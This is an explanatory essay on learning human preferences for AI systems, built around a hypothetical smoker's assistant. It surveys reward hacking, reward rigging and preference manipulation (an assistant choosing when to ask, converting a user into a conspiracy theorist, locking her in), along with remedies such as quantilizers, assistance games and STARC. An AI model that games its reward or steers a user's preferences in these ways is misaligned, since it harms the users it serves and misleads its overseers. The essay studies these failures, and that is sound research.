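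The errors in a learned utility function are often mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologies probably did little harm in the training data, but a system that maximises the score can raise it by apologising all the time.

More data helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one, which stood in for human judgement. They then tested best-of-$N$ with $N$ as high as 8,192. In their theory, the true gain can't exceed roughly

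$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question, and $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards. $K$ measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting point. Once $K$ passes $\ln(pM)$, further optimisation can't bring reliable gains and may do harm.

The best gains in the experiments followed the predicted curve closely. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ grows by only about 40%. By the same formula, doubling the safe amount of optimisation requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The theory assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, and no humans judged the answers, so the exact rate may not apply to people.

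Rewards that combine several scores can fail in a similar way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned separate points for searching, giving citations, following a format and being correct. As training continued, its score rose while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Correctness was the hardest to earn, and the agent could collect the other points without it. A weighted sum of the smoker's preferences would give a system the same incentive if some of them were much easier to satisfy than others. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger failure in a legal model. On 320 test questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong during training and 4 went from wrong to right, while the answers gained citations and legal jargon.

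These failures are far from catastrophic, and designers could detect them because they had correct answers to compare with. Nobody has correct answers about how the smoker should live. The experiments also don't test Armstrong's argument directly, since none of these systems was estimating an ideal synthesis of human preferences.

### Steering the answer

The cases so far assume a utility function that is wrong but fixed. A machine that keeps learning while it acts can also influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks the mother because it can earn reward more easily as a banker.

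The smoker's assistant could do the same by choosing when to ask her what she wants. Suppose it may ask only once. In the morning she will say "help me quit", and in the evening "order cigarettes". Helping her quit is hard and would earn 1 point, while ordering cigarettes would earn 10, so the assistant waits until evening. Even if asking in the evening lost 1 point under both possible reward functions, the assistant would still wait, because it would end up with 9 points instead of 1.

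This is rigging. Let $h$ be a complete history of what the machine does and observes, and let $\bar{R}(h)$ be the average of the reward functions that the learning process considers possible after $h$, weighted by their probabilities. A learning process is unriggable if, from every point onwards,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar{R}(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. In other words, the machine can't change what it expects to learn. The assistant fails this test because it chooses the reward function when it chooses the time of day.

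A stricter condition is that the learning process should be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the machine can discover but not change. If the smoker would give the same answer at any hour and the assistant doesn't know what it is, asking her is ordinary learning.

A learning process can be unriggable and still open to influence. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Each reward is still equally likely, so the swap doesn't rig the process on average. But the machine will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

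A machine may also avoid learning. In one simulation, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but an agent that hasn't asked gives the two careers equal weight. It goes for the banker's money without asking and expects 4.9 points, but the correct function gives it −0.1. Similarly, an assistant that suspects the smoker has decided to quit could gain by never raising the subject.

Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the reward on a counterfactual, so that the machine would maximise the reward function the person would have given if nobody had switched it on. The machine can still influence what the person says, but this no longer affects its goal. The drawback is that designers have to settle much more in advance, because a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. They also have to choose the counterfactual. In the career simulations, the agent followed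 the mother's answer only because the researchers had made asking her the default.

### Preferences that change because of the machine

A person's preferences can change even when her assistant asks her no questions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first, and the system loses 100 points. Once converted, he gives it 100 points each time it shows him more conspiracy content. A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

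They compare eight rules for choosing which preferences should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the machine for making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Ignores any objection she had along the way |
| Those she has at the start | Can lock her in, or make her miserable for the sake of an old goal |
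| Those she would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping her preferences improve |
| Those she has at each moment, if the machine leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and makes the machine less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Leaves the hardest choice to the designer |
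| All those she could come to have, if every one favours the machine's plan over inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Armstrong's function, which records preferences around one moment, is closest to the third row. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that follows his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him working as one.

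More recent studies have begun to measure such effects. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days, and only some of the models adapted to the user. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated use, not from personalisation, which complicates attempts to control influence by restricting what a machine knows about its user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, using decisions with real stakes about policy, finance and health in three countries. Both measures matter for the smoker's assistant, because frequent attempts that fail call for a different response from rare ones that work.

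In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in total and in any one step. Such limits would rule out a sudden conversion like Bob's. But the size of a change doesn't show whether the smoker changed her mind because of good information or clever pressure, and she may want a large change, such as losing the wish to smoke.

### Keeping the machine uncertain

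One remedy is to have the machine consider several utility functions instead of acting only on its best guess. Suppose the assistant gives a 10% probability to a function that assigns −100 to locking the smoker in. The expected utility of locking her in falls from 10 to −1, so the assistant chooses the walk, which is worth 6. If the probability is only 1%, however, locking her in is still worth 8.9, and the assistant does it. Uncertainty helps only if the machine gives enough probability to a utility function that reflects the right objection. Armstrong mentions arguments that a machine which handles uncertainty properly would have no Goodhart problem, and notes that others dispute them.

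The machine also has to use its uncertainty for the person's benefit. Benavoli and colleagues compare rules a machine might use to choose suggestions. One rule selects the suggestion with the largest expected improvement in the person's utility. Another, which they call "corporate", maximises the chance that she picks the suggestion over the status quo. Both use the same uncertain estimates, but the corporate rule would select a slight improvement she is likely to accept over a large one she might refuse.

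### Avoiding unfamiliar situations

Armstrong's small penalty on ambiguous extreme situations is a form of conservatism, and it would help with errors caused by a machine leaving the range of its data. *From Curiosity to Caution* tested a related idea by subtracting an estimate of uncertainty from the reward model's score for each answer. Accuracy then kept improving as $N$ grew. An earlier method had been too conservative and rejected better answers that were only slightly unusual.

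A penalty has to be larger than the error it guards against, and designers don't know how large that error is. The penalty also works only if the machine recognises the situation as unfamiliar. It may not do so in the railway example, where two switches in ordinary positions are enough to cause the crash. A strong penalty might also rule out a new treatment that would help the smoker quit.

### Optimising less

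A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the available actions instead of taking the single best. Suppose the assistant ranks the evening plans by learned utility and draws from the top 10% of its starting distribution. Locking her in makes up 0.1 of those 10 percentage points, so the assistant does so with 1% probability. The average true value is 7.92, which is better than any row in the earlier table. If the assistant drew from the top 0.1%, it would lock her in every time.

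The method can multiply the starting probability of a bad action by at most $1/q$. This protects her only if bad actions are rare to begin with, and the risk accumulates. If the risk of a night behind a locked door is 1% each evening, the chance that it happens at least once in 100 evenings is about 63%. *MONA* (2025) adds that it is hard to judge what counts as good enough.

Developers of language models more often penalise a system for moving away from a base policy, as RLHF does. *MONA* argues that distance from the base policy has no particular connection with risk. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) adds that a cautious imitator used as the base policy can't rule out many actions in a new situation, so the penalty for taking them is small just when protection matters most. It proposes instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which takes up human time.

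Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a learned reward with very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it weakly enough. It is difficult to find the right amount of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a rough guide for best-of-$N$, but nothing comparable exists for an assistant that manages somebody's life.

Limits also reduce what a system can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general restriction on optimisation would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans. In this approach, people approve the system's steps, and training ignores the later consequences of those steps. This prevented some multi-step exploits in the tests the paper cites. Carroll and colleagues' results suggest caution, since a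 recommender that looks only one step ahead still has an incentive to show clickbait.

### Checking the result before use

Armstrong also suggests that people, or an AI acting for them, check the finished function against a short list of requirements before anyone uses it. He thinks such a "Last Judge" makes sense when the harm from an error would outweigh the benefit of getting the function exactly right.

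The fragility theorems suggest checking a utility function by examining the states it ranks highest. This is much better than comparing the function with a person's answers on randomly chosen cases, because a catastrophic function can match nearly all of those answers. In the railway example, looking at the agent's top-ranked state is enough to reveal the crash. In Cross and colleagues' finite model, this check always exposes a catastrophic function, because every state such a function ranks highest is among those people value least.

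Outside the model, the system's highest-scoring plan may be one that no one can evaluate. The smoker could easily veto a locked door, but she would find it much harder to judge a plan for the next ten years of her life, especially if the machine that made the plan also wrote its description.

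## How do researchers compare proposals?

A designer who can't check a machine's whole plan for the smoker's life has to decide in advance which learning method to trust. Researchers compare methods partly by what each one assumes about people and partly by how it scores on tests. Most of the tests compare a learned reward with a known true one. Nobody knows the smoker's true reward, so these tests can't be applied directly to the smoker, even though they look more objective than a comparison of assumptions.

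### Four types of method

Armstrong divides ways of establishing human preferences into four types, which he calls "assume true", "proxy measures", "best fit" and "modelled irrationality".

Assume-true methods suppose that a person has a real reward function and knows it. The machine is then trying to learn something that already exists, so at first it has no incentive to manipulate her. But people have no access to such a function. When a smoker says one thing and does another, the machine needs a model of her irrationality, and some models will again give it an incentive to manipulate her.

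Proxy measures have the opposite strength and weakness. The designer defines a person's preferences by something observable, such as her answers to questions, and so doesn't have to assume anything impossible about her. However, a machine that scores well when she gives particular answers can try to influence them. RLHF largely relies on a proxy measure, because its reward model predicts what raters will choose.

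With a best-fit method, the designer looks for the utility function that suits a person best, without assuming that the person knows it or that any single measurement defines it. Armstrong once suggested estimating the complexity of human values and accepting only functions of about that complexity. His later theorem with Mindermann weakens this idea, because absurd explanations can also meet a complexity requirement.

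In modelled irrationality, the designer describes people's biases, labels them as mistakes and tells the machine how to correct for them. The more complete the description, the more the rest of a person's behaviour resembles that of an ideal agent, which also makes the other three types work better. An accurate description would even show what a person knows, and so which statements would mislead her. But any bias the description omits will look like a preference. Armstrong thought some automated version of this type might be best. His later synthesis combines it with best fit by fitting one function to contradictory evidence and using the person's meta-preferences to discount some of that evidence.

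### Assistance games

The main assume-true method is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now often call it an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward,

$$R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the actions of the human and the machine. The parameters $\theta$ describe what the person wants. She knows them from the start, and the machine has to work them out from what she does.

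Ordinary IRL assumes that a person acts as if she were alone. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way is not the best strategy in an assistance game. Suppose the smoker is equally likely to want to quit or to cut down. In the morning she can have a coffee, worth 1 to her either way, or throw away her lighter, worth 0. Her assistant then cancels her cigarette order or halves it, which is worth 3 if it matches her goal and 0 if it doesn't. If she always has the coffee, the assistant has to guess, and together they average 2.5. If she throws away the lighter only when she wants to quit, and the assistant understands why, they average 3.5.

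Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games avoid two faults of RLHF. RLHF rewards deception when a rater is fooled into approving a bad answer, but in an assistance game the assistant's score depends on the hidden reward and not on the rater's approval. The assistant also has a reason to ask questions. If a question lowers the smoker's reward by 0.5 and reveals which goal she has, asking is worth 2.5 to the assistant and guessing is worth 1.5.

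Good strategies are hard to compute. With ten possible preferences and five possible actions on each side, even a single exchange allows $5^{15}$ pairs of strategies, or about 30 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is rational. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes the computation as too slow for an assistant to do while running, and offers an exact solution for problems in which one step is enough to resolve the machine's uncertainty.

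*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an open question closely related to P versus NP.

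For the guarantee to apply to the smoker, the machine must see the true reward after every round, and she must follow a learning algorithm of her own. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the machine does, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what she wants.

The largest practical test is in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses it had never seen, drawn from more than $10^{400}$ possible designs. With standard reinforcement learning, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. Their method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the design and the human's next action, and a separate search procedure to plan from those predictions. With a simulated human,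 the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert.

When the researchers recorded people playing, the screen showed the target house as a transparent blueprint, so every player knew exactly what to build and the assume-true assumption was correct. The assumption may not hold for the smoker, who isn't shown a goal in this way.

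Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) comes close, though it doesn't describe its method as an assistance game. It trained a small language model in conversations with simulated users, and every trained version did better than the original. Some versions learned from the simulated user's satisfaction, which is again a proxy measure, because an assistant would be rewarded for fooling the simulated user.

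### Other ways of sorting proposals

Researchers have no standard classification of proposals. Turchin and Denkenberger reviewed what 22 authors in AI safety had written about the nature of human values up to early 2019 and found that the theories contradicted one another.

Sammy Martin's *The Value Definition Problem* (2019) compares the targets that proposals give an AI by how much easier each makes alignment, how competent the AI has to be to pursue it, and how good the result would be. Targets also differ in how direct they are. Writing down a utility function is very direct, while coherent extrapolated volition leaves the AI to work out most of what to value. For the smoker, "do what her purchases imply" needs little competence but could lead to a poor result. "Do what she would want if she were wiser" could lead to a better one, but the AI has to be able to work out what she would want.

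Gordon Worley ranks approaches by their risk of a false positive, in which people expect a method to work, try it, and end up at least as badly off as if they had done nothing. In *Comparing AI Alignment Approaches to Minimize False Positive*, he considers learning values from observation safer than iterated distillation and amplification, in which people and an AI work together and developers repeatedly train a new AI to match the combined system. He argues that the second approach also requires inferring what people care about, and adds further risks. He considers both safer than giving an AI the right decision rules from the outset, which offers fewer chances to stop and check.

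The argument isn't consistent, because amplification also offers more chances to stop and check than learning values all at once does. Worley says his main aim was to demonstrate the method of comparison. His categories are also too broad to help with the smoker, since IRL, CIRL and Armstrong's synthesis would all count as learning values from observation.

*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* groups approaches that reject the idea of one correct set of values. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider how two people decide who gets the last cookie when they have no common scale for comparing how much each would enjoy it. In their view, the outcome is a convention that could have been different, and a machine should predict which convention the two will settle on. If the smoker's resolute and tempted moods were the two parties, her habit of buying on working days and abstaining at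 weekends might already be their convention, in which case a machine would have no reason to help her quit.

### What theory and prediction can test

The identifiability and misspecification theorems described earlier show what a method would learn from unlimited data when its behavioural model is right and when it is wrong, respectively. They don't show how much data a method needs or how often the bad cases occur.

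How much these results matter depends on what the designer uses IRL for. Skalse and Abate observe that if the designer only wants to copy behaviour, it doesn't matter whether the inferred preferences are the real ones, as long as they help with the copying. It does matter if the designer wants to help the smoker.

A more practical test is to have the learner predict choices it hasn't seen, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. Ellis and Huang used this test, but it also gives a method credit for predicting people's consistent mistakes.

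Another drawback of scoring models by how well they predict single moves is that the best predictor may not be the best model of a person for training an assistant. In the Minecraft experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. The one that best predicted individual moves had learned purely by imitation, but its small errors accumulated. Working alone for ten minutes, it completed 41% of a house, while real players completed 80%. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted moves slightly less well but completed 75%, and models of this kind seemed to produce the most helpful assistants.

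### Distance from the true reward

When researchers know the true reward, they can test a proposal most directly by having a machine optimise the learned reward and measuring its regret under the true one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that a bad result could come from the optimiser rather than the learned reward. Checking the learned reward on stored examples takes less computation, but optimisation leads to situations unlike those examples.

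They propose measuring the distance between the two reward functions after standardising both. STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison". The procedure first removes differences that can't affect how policies rank. One way to do this is to replace $R$ with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state and $V^{\pi}$ is the value of following some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The procedure then divides the result by its overall size, so that units don't matter, and measures the distance between the two standardised functions.

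Suppose the smoker has the same three options every day, and her true rewards are 4 for having nothing, 2 for gum and 0 for a cigarette. If the fixed policy is to choose at random, the formula just subtracts the average, which leaves 2, 0 and −2. Dividing these by their size, 2.83 (the square root of the sum of their squares), gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. With this choice of size and distance, the distance between two reward functions ranges from 0 if they rank policies the same way to 2 if they rank them in the opposite order.

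| Learned reward for nothing, gum, cigarette | Distance without standardising | STARC distance | Value lost if the machine picks its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10 | 54.8 | 0 | None |
| 4, 0, 2 | 2.8 | 1 | None |
| 2, 4, 0 | 2.8 | 1 | Half |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.2 | 2 | All |

Without standardising, the harmless function in the top row looks by far the worst. The function in the second row causes the smoker no loss while "nothing" is an option, but if the assistant had to choose between gum and a cigarette, it would choose the cigarette. The STARC distance accounts for such cases because it limits the regret from preferring any policy to any other. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case regret is small, and a large distance means that the regret is large for some pair of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to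 constant factors.

Researchers also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures. Estimates from samples can be less accurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, two functions with a true distance of 0 had an estimated distance of 0.9, although the estimates still put the tested functions in the right order.

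The distance also depends on where each action leads, so a learned reward that is close to the smoker's true one at the kiosk may be far from it in another setting. Most importantly, researchers must know the true reward to calculate the distance.

### Reward-model benchmarks

Developers of language models avoid that problem by testing reward models on questions whose good and bad answers they can identify independently. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and ties. In most cases, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The ties are questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a reward model should prefer every correct answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one colour. In mid-2025, the best model averaged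 84% but scored only 66% on precise instructions.

Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-$N$ results on other tasks. The scores predicted results much less well in reinforcement learning, which Malik and colleagues tested with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored between about 50% and 69% led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring ones gave little or no improvement because they came from a different base model than the system being trained.

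Accuracy isn't enough, partly because training also needs clear differences between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that improvement during training was strongly associated with how widely a reward model's scores varied, but might not be with accuracy alone. A reward model could rank every answer correctly but score them so similarly that the system barely learned which was better.

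Narrower benchmarks can predict performance well within their own domain. *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between scores on its tool-use benchmark and later performance with best-of-$N$. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 for web tasks, though from only five reward models.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is closer to the smoker's case because it tests whether reward models fit individual users. It predicted later performance better than two other personalised benchmarks, and it scored 0.92 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. But its full ranking correlated with the later ranking at only 0.26 for best-of-$N$ and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, so it is evidently still difficult to predict which reward model will serve particular people best.

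None of these benchmarks includes a verified answer to whether the smoker should have a cigarette. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong recommends judging the learning procedure itself, because the true reward may be unknowable or may not exist. He compares this to defining victory in a contest as the official result. Under that definition, someone can win by cheating if the referee conceals it, and the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable for their purpose.

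### The smoker under five methods

Suppose that every evening the smoker cancels the next day's cigarette delivery, but then buys a pack at the kiosk that day. When asked whether she would rather be a smoker or a non-smoker next year, she says "non-smoker" nine times in ten.

IRL with assumed optimality again infers from the purchases that she prefers to smoke, so it has to explain the cancellations by some other preference, perhaps for packs from the kiosk over delivered ones.

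A bias model can explain both acts. Suppose a pack gives her pleasure $P$ at once and causes harm $H$ nine days later, and she discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$. At the kiosk she weighs the harm at $H/10$, so buying implies that $P$ exceeds $H/10$. The evening before, the pleasure and the harm are both a day further off, so cancelling implies that $H/11$ exceeds $P/2$. The harm is therefore between 5.5 and 10 times as large as the pleasure, and a machine that gives both full weight will help her quit. This conclusion assumes that she discounts this way and that her discounting is a mistake.

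Suppose a woman is asked whether she prefers smoking or not smoking, and her answers strongly favor not smoking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses only those answers. It trains the reward model to fit them, even if she gives them partly because they sound sensible.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the assistant assumes that the user has one goal and knows it. If a user's cancellation suggests that she wants to quit but her purchase suggests that she doesn't, the assistant may remain unsure and ask. If she says "help me quit", it can treat her purchases as slips, provided the designer's model of her allows for them. If the model treats everything she does as a deliberate signal, the assistant will interpret her next purchase as a change of instructions.

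Partial-preference synthesis starts from the comparisons she makes in her head. With the earlier weights, and with less weight on the craving because she disowns it, quitting ranks first however the machine records her reasons. This result depends on treating those comparisons as preferences and on weighting them correctly.

Four of the methods can therefore support quitting, but they are not independent evidence for it, because each relies on a designer's decision to trust what she says or thinks on reflection over what she does at the kiosk.

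The proposals no longer agree if a company offers her the harmless, free and equally addictive cigarette. Under the bias model, only the pleasure remains, so the machine recommends it. The RLHF reward model has no comparisons that include this cigarette, so the score it gives depends on how it generalises. A CIRL assistant could ask her, if its designers had included a goal such as "not being dependent" among her possible goals. In the synthesis, the answer depends on whether the machine has found a separate partial preference for self-control, and on how much weight that preference has.

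| Method | Assumption | Unit of preference | Data | Combination rule | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL with optimality | She always does what is best for her | A reward for each state or action | Purchases and cancellations | One reward function has to fit everything | Treats lapses as wants |
| Bias model | Her mistakes follow a known pattern | The reward left after correcting for bias | The same behaviour | One reward function and one set of biases fitted together | Treats unlisted biases as wants |
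| RLHF | Her answers show what to satisfy | A score for each option | Comparisons | One score has to fit all the answers | Mixes her moods and rewards influencing her answers |
| CIRL | She knows her goal and acts on it | The hidden parameters $\theta$ | Her actions, questions and corrections | Update the probability of each possible goal | Has no place for a goal she hasn't formed |
| Partial-preference synthesis | Comparisons in her mental models are preferences | One comparison along one line of variation | Short questions and, in principle, brain activity | Weighted least squares, adjusted by meta-preferences | Depends on weights and defaults that nobody can check |

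### Principled patches and the bitter lesson

Armstrong's synthesis is the hardest of the five to carry out, but he argues that it is also useful as a target, because designers who know what they are ultimately trying to compute can improve the practical methods consistently. Without a target, they have to rely on intuition, which may give no guidance in unfamiliar situations, and their repairs are more likely to be isolated patches than general rules.

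The earlier reward model ranked gum above having nothing because it mixed data from the smoker's different moods. A designer could remove gum from the list, but the same problem would arise with nicotine lozenges. A designer aiming at weighted partial preferences would notice that the data lacked the smoker's mood and the strength of each preference, and would collect both.

Armstrong also argues that agreement between practical methods is a poor substitute for a theory. Choices, statements and later regret are measures of what a person wants, and they usually roughly agree. In an extreme situation they may all diverge, and he thinks asking which one to follow would then be a mistake, because by that point none of them need track anything fundamental. A reader objected that some idealised procedures are more than another measure. In one proposal, simulated people in ideal surroundings would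 try to work out which measure is right.

Principled patches are more consistent because they share a target, but if that target is wrong, the patches will be consistently wrong too. Armstrong chose to define preferences as comparisons in mental models, and another researcher could patch the same reward model to fit a different definition.

Charlie Steiner objects that Armstrong's target contains too much hand-designed detail. He compares it to early image recognition, in which researchers built in features and reasoning steps that made sense to them. Much larger models with far fewer hand-made parts did better, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Steiner suspects that value learning will follow the same pattern, and he would drop some of Armstrong's details so that large models and more computing power can solve those parts of the problem.

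Steiner doesn't think that scale alone will be enough. A reader commented on his post that the main problem is generalising well, which machine learning has to solve anyway. The reader suggested that a machine could list every reasonable way to extend what people have told it, find cases where these disagree, and ask about them. Steiner replied that generalising can mean several things. For example, a system that has learned to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary may read new examples of those numbers perfectly and still fail on 33. The training data don't determine how to extend the conversion to larger numbers, so that information has to come from the design of the model and its training. He also doubted that people could reliably answer questions about the far future.

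Language models have since strengthened the first part of his case, because they can supply many of the assumptions about people that researchers once had to write by hand. But a large model will answer a question about the harmless cigarette whether or not its training has settled the question. To decide whether that answer is right, a designer still needs some definition of what the smoker wants, which Armstrong's synthesis tries to provide.
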